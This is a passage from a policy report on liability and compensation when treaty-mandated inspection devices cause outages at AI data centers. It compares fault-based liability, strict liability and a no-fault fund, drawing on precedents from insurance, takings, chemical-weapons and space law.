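Other outages are harder to attribute. In January 2025, customers of five large operators lost service, and Roskomnadzor at first said it didn't know why. About an hour later it announced that its staff had restored the network, according to Meduza's *Internet users in Russia report widespread service outages* (2025). The regulator's role in the repair suggests that the filtering boxes were at fault, but doesn't prove it.

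A newer Russian law releases operators from some claims. Parliament passed it in February 2026, and President Putin signed it the same month, according to The Moscow Times (2026). The law requires operators to suspend service when the security service, the FSB, asks them to. Business Magazine's *Russia passes law obliging telecom operators to cut off communications* (2026) reports that operators are not liable to subscribers for these interruptions. Meduza's *Russia is set to grant the FSB total control over communications shutdowns* (2026) explains that the exemption applies even if the shutdown breaks the operator's contract with a customer.

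This exemption covers shutdowns that the FSB orders. It doesn't clearly apply when a filtering box crashes by itself.

If a treaty device took an AI company's service offline, the company would want protection from its customers' claims. Releasing the company from liability would shift the loss to customers, who had no say in the agreement and can't make the equipment more reliable. A government that grants such a release should also give customers a way to claim compensation.

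### Insurance

Insurance probably wouldn't help with a six-hour stop, though it would help with a disaster. Policies that cover lost income after a cyber incident commonly exclude the first 8 to 12 hours. Large companies also bear the first part of any loss themselves. United Airlines had $200 million of cyber insurance when CrowdStrike's update failed, but only for losses above $50 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). A host with the same policy would bear the whole $5.1 million. Ordinary property insurance usually covers lost income only after physical damage, which a halted training run may not involve.

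Insurers also often refuse to cover losses from war, government orders, defective design and attacks by foreign states. Most of these exclusions could apply to a device that a rival government supplied and the host's own government required. If nobody can tell whether the device failed by accident, the insurer has reason to suspect an attack, which the host has reason to deny. Courts sometimes read such exclusions narrowly. In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court held that a war exclusion did not let insurers refuse Merck's claim over NotPetya, malware that the US government attributed to Russia's military.

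Insurers can disagree about a claim even when their policies have identical wording. United says seven insurers paid their full shares of the CrowdStrike loss, while an eighth, Homesite, refused to pay its $5 million. Much of the dispute is about an endorsement (an addition to the policy) that covers compensation United legally owed its passengers. Homesite argues that third parties have already fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. In January 2026, in a separate case about an earlier outage at Southwest Airlines, a Texas court took a broad view of which costs count as a loss, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win*.

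A host should therefore ask for an endorsement that names the treaty equipment, states that the exclusion for government orders doesn't apply when that equipment fails by accident, and sets a price per accelerator-hour. The insurer would probably charge more if the inspecting party's immunity prevented it from recovering what it paid out.

### Claims against the host's own government

The host's own government may be the easiest party to sue, because it signed the agreement and required the company to accept the equipment. In the United States, the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a New York law took a landlord's property by forcing her to keep a cable television box and wires on her building. The occupation was permanent, so its small size did not matter.

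A treaty meter bolted into a switchboard looks similar, but the compensation might be tiny. New York had set the usual fee for a cable installation at one dollar. Compensation for the space a device occupies is also separate from compensation for an accident. An accident would normally lead to a negligence claim. The law that allows such claims against the federal government excludes claims over many policy decisions and does not permit strict liability (liability without proof of fault). A foreign inspector also would not normally count as a federal employee.

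In 1998, Congress passed a law to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention that lets American companies sue their own government over property that international inspectors take or wrongs they commit, and the government can't claim sovereign immunity. If a company presents a plausible case that inspectors leaked its trade secrets, the government has to disprove it. For an AI company, this is probably the best existing model, because the company can sue in a familiar court and leave its government to seek repayment abroad.

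Governments have also paid for installation. A 1994 US law on wiretapping authorized $500 million to reimburse telephone companies for modifying older equipment. An AI agreement could fund retrofits the same way, but the host would still need a separate right to compensation for outages.

### Fault, strict liability or a fund

The drafters of an AI agreement could choose among three basic models.

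With fault-based liability, the host has to prove that the inspecting party was careless or broke a rule, that this caused the outage, and how much it lost. This gives the inspecting party a reason to follow procedures, but also a reason to withhold evidence. It works badly for small, frequent failures. Suppose tapped links fail *r* times as often as untapped ones. The chance that the tap caused any particular failure is:

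chance = (r − 1) ÷ r

If taps make failures 50% more common, *r* is 1.5 and the chance that a tap caused a given failure is one in three. A court that requires a claim to be more likely true than not would reject every claim, even though the taps caused a third of the failures. Without better evidence about individual failures, the host would win only if the taps more than doubled the failure rate.

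Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the host still has to prove the cause and the loss. The clearest example in treaty law is the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which makes a state that launches a space object absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. If it damages another state's object in space, the claimant has to prove fault. The distinction makes sense because satellite operators agreed to the risk, unlike people on the ground. A host government that signs an AI agreement is more like the satellite operator, but a technician burned by an arc flash is closer to someone on the ground.

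The Convention would also be poorly suited to claims for lost computing time, because it defines damage as death, injury, and loss of or damage to property. Strict liability does not guarantee quick or full payment either. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981.

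Strict liability would push the inspecting party to choose reliable devices and install fewer of them. But it would also reward a host for blaming treaty equipment. Presuming the device was at fault whenever an outage soon followed its installation would be especially unfair, because large clusters stop so often that the timing may be a coincidence.

A no-fault fund pays fixed amounts for listed events. The US vaccine injury program works this way. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, funds the program. The program presumes that a vaccine caused certain injuries if they appear within set times, unless the government shows that something else was responsible. The *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* also provides an international fund, which adds money from member states when a country's own compensation runs out. The convention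 always covers death, injury and property damage, but its coverage of many purely economic losses depends on the law of the court that hears the claim.

| Model | What the host must prove | Effect on the inspecting party | Effect on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based | Carelessness or a breach, the cause and the loss | Follows procedures, may hide mistakes | Keeps good records, may get nothing for unexplained failures |
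| Strict liability | The cause and the loss | Chooses reliable devices, may avoid useful ones | Has a reason to blame the devices |
| No-fault fund | That a listed event occurred and how long it lasted | Little reason to improve unless its payments rise with failures | May recover slowly if the rate is too generous |

### A fund for lost computing time

The best arrangement is probably a no-fault fund for lost computing time and strict liability for injuries, fires and damaged hardware. Lost time is common, hard to attribute and easy to price. Injuries and fires should be rare, and the people harmed may have had no part in the agreement.

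Suppose the fund pays $4 per accelerator-hour, leaves the first hour to the host and stops after 72 hours. For the six-hour outage at the start:

100,000 × (6 − 1) × $4 = $2 million

The fund could pay at most $28.4 million for one outage at this cluster. Its hourly rate is well below the $8.50 rental price, so the host still has a reason to restart quickly. But the rate is above the machines' cost of about $1.10 per hour, so an owner with no urgent use for them could profit from a long outage. The fund should therefore refuse to pay for delays that the host could have avoided. It also should not tie any payment to a launch date.

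The unpaid first hour would exclude most short stops, which together could cost more than the long ones. In the earlier example, 50,000 inline devices each fail once per 10 million hours. If every failure stopped the cluster for an hour, there would be about 44 stops a year, costing $37 million at rental prices. At the failure rate of Alibaba's network links, the annual cost would be about $286 million.

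The parties could settle claims for these short stops once a year by comparing how often tapped and untapped links stopped. The fund would pay for the extra stops on tapped links, and nobody would have to decide which ones the taps had caused. If the inspecting party's contributions to the fund rose with these payments, it would have a direct reason to improve its devices.

If two countries monitor each other, each would pay and receive compensation, so they could settle only the difference. If they have similar numbers of data centers and similar equipment, that difference might be small. Even so, each side should deposit money with a neutral bank beforehand, because a government angry about an outage may not pay promptly. A deposit of $100 million would cover 50 outages like the one above.
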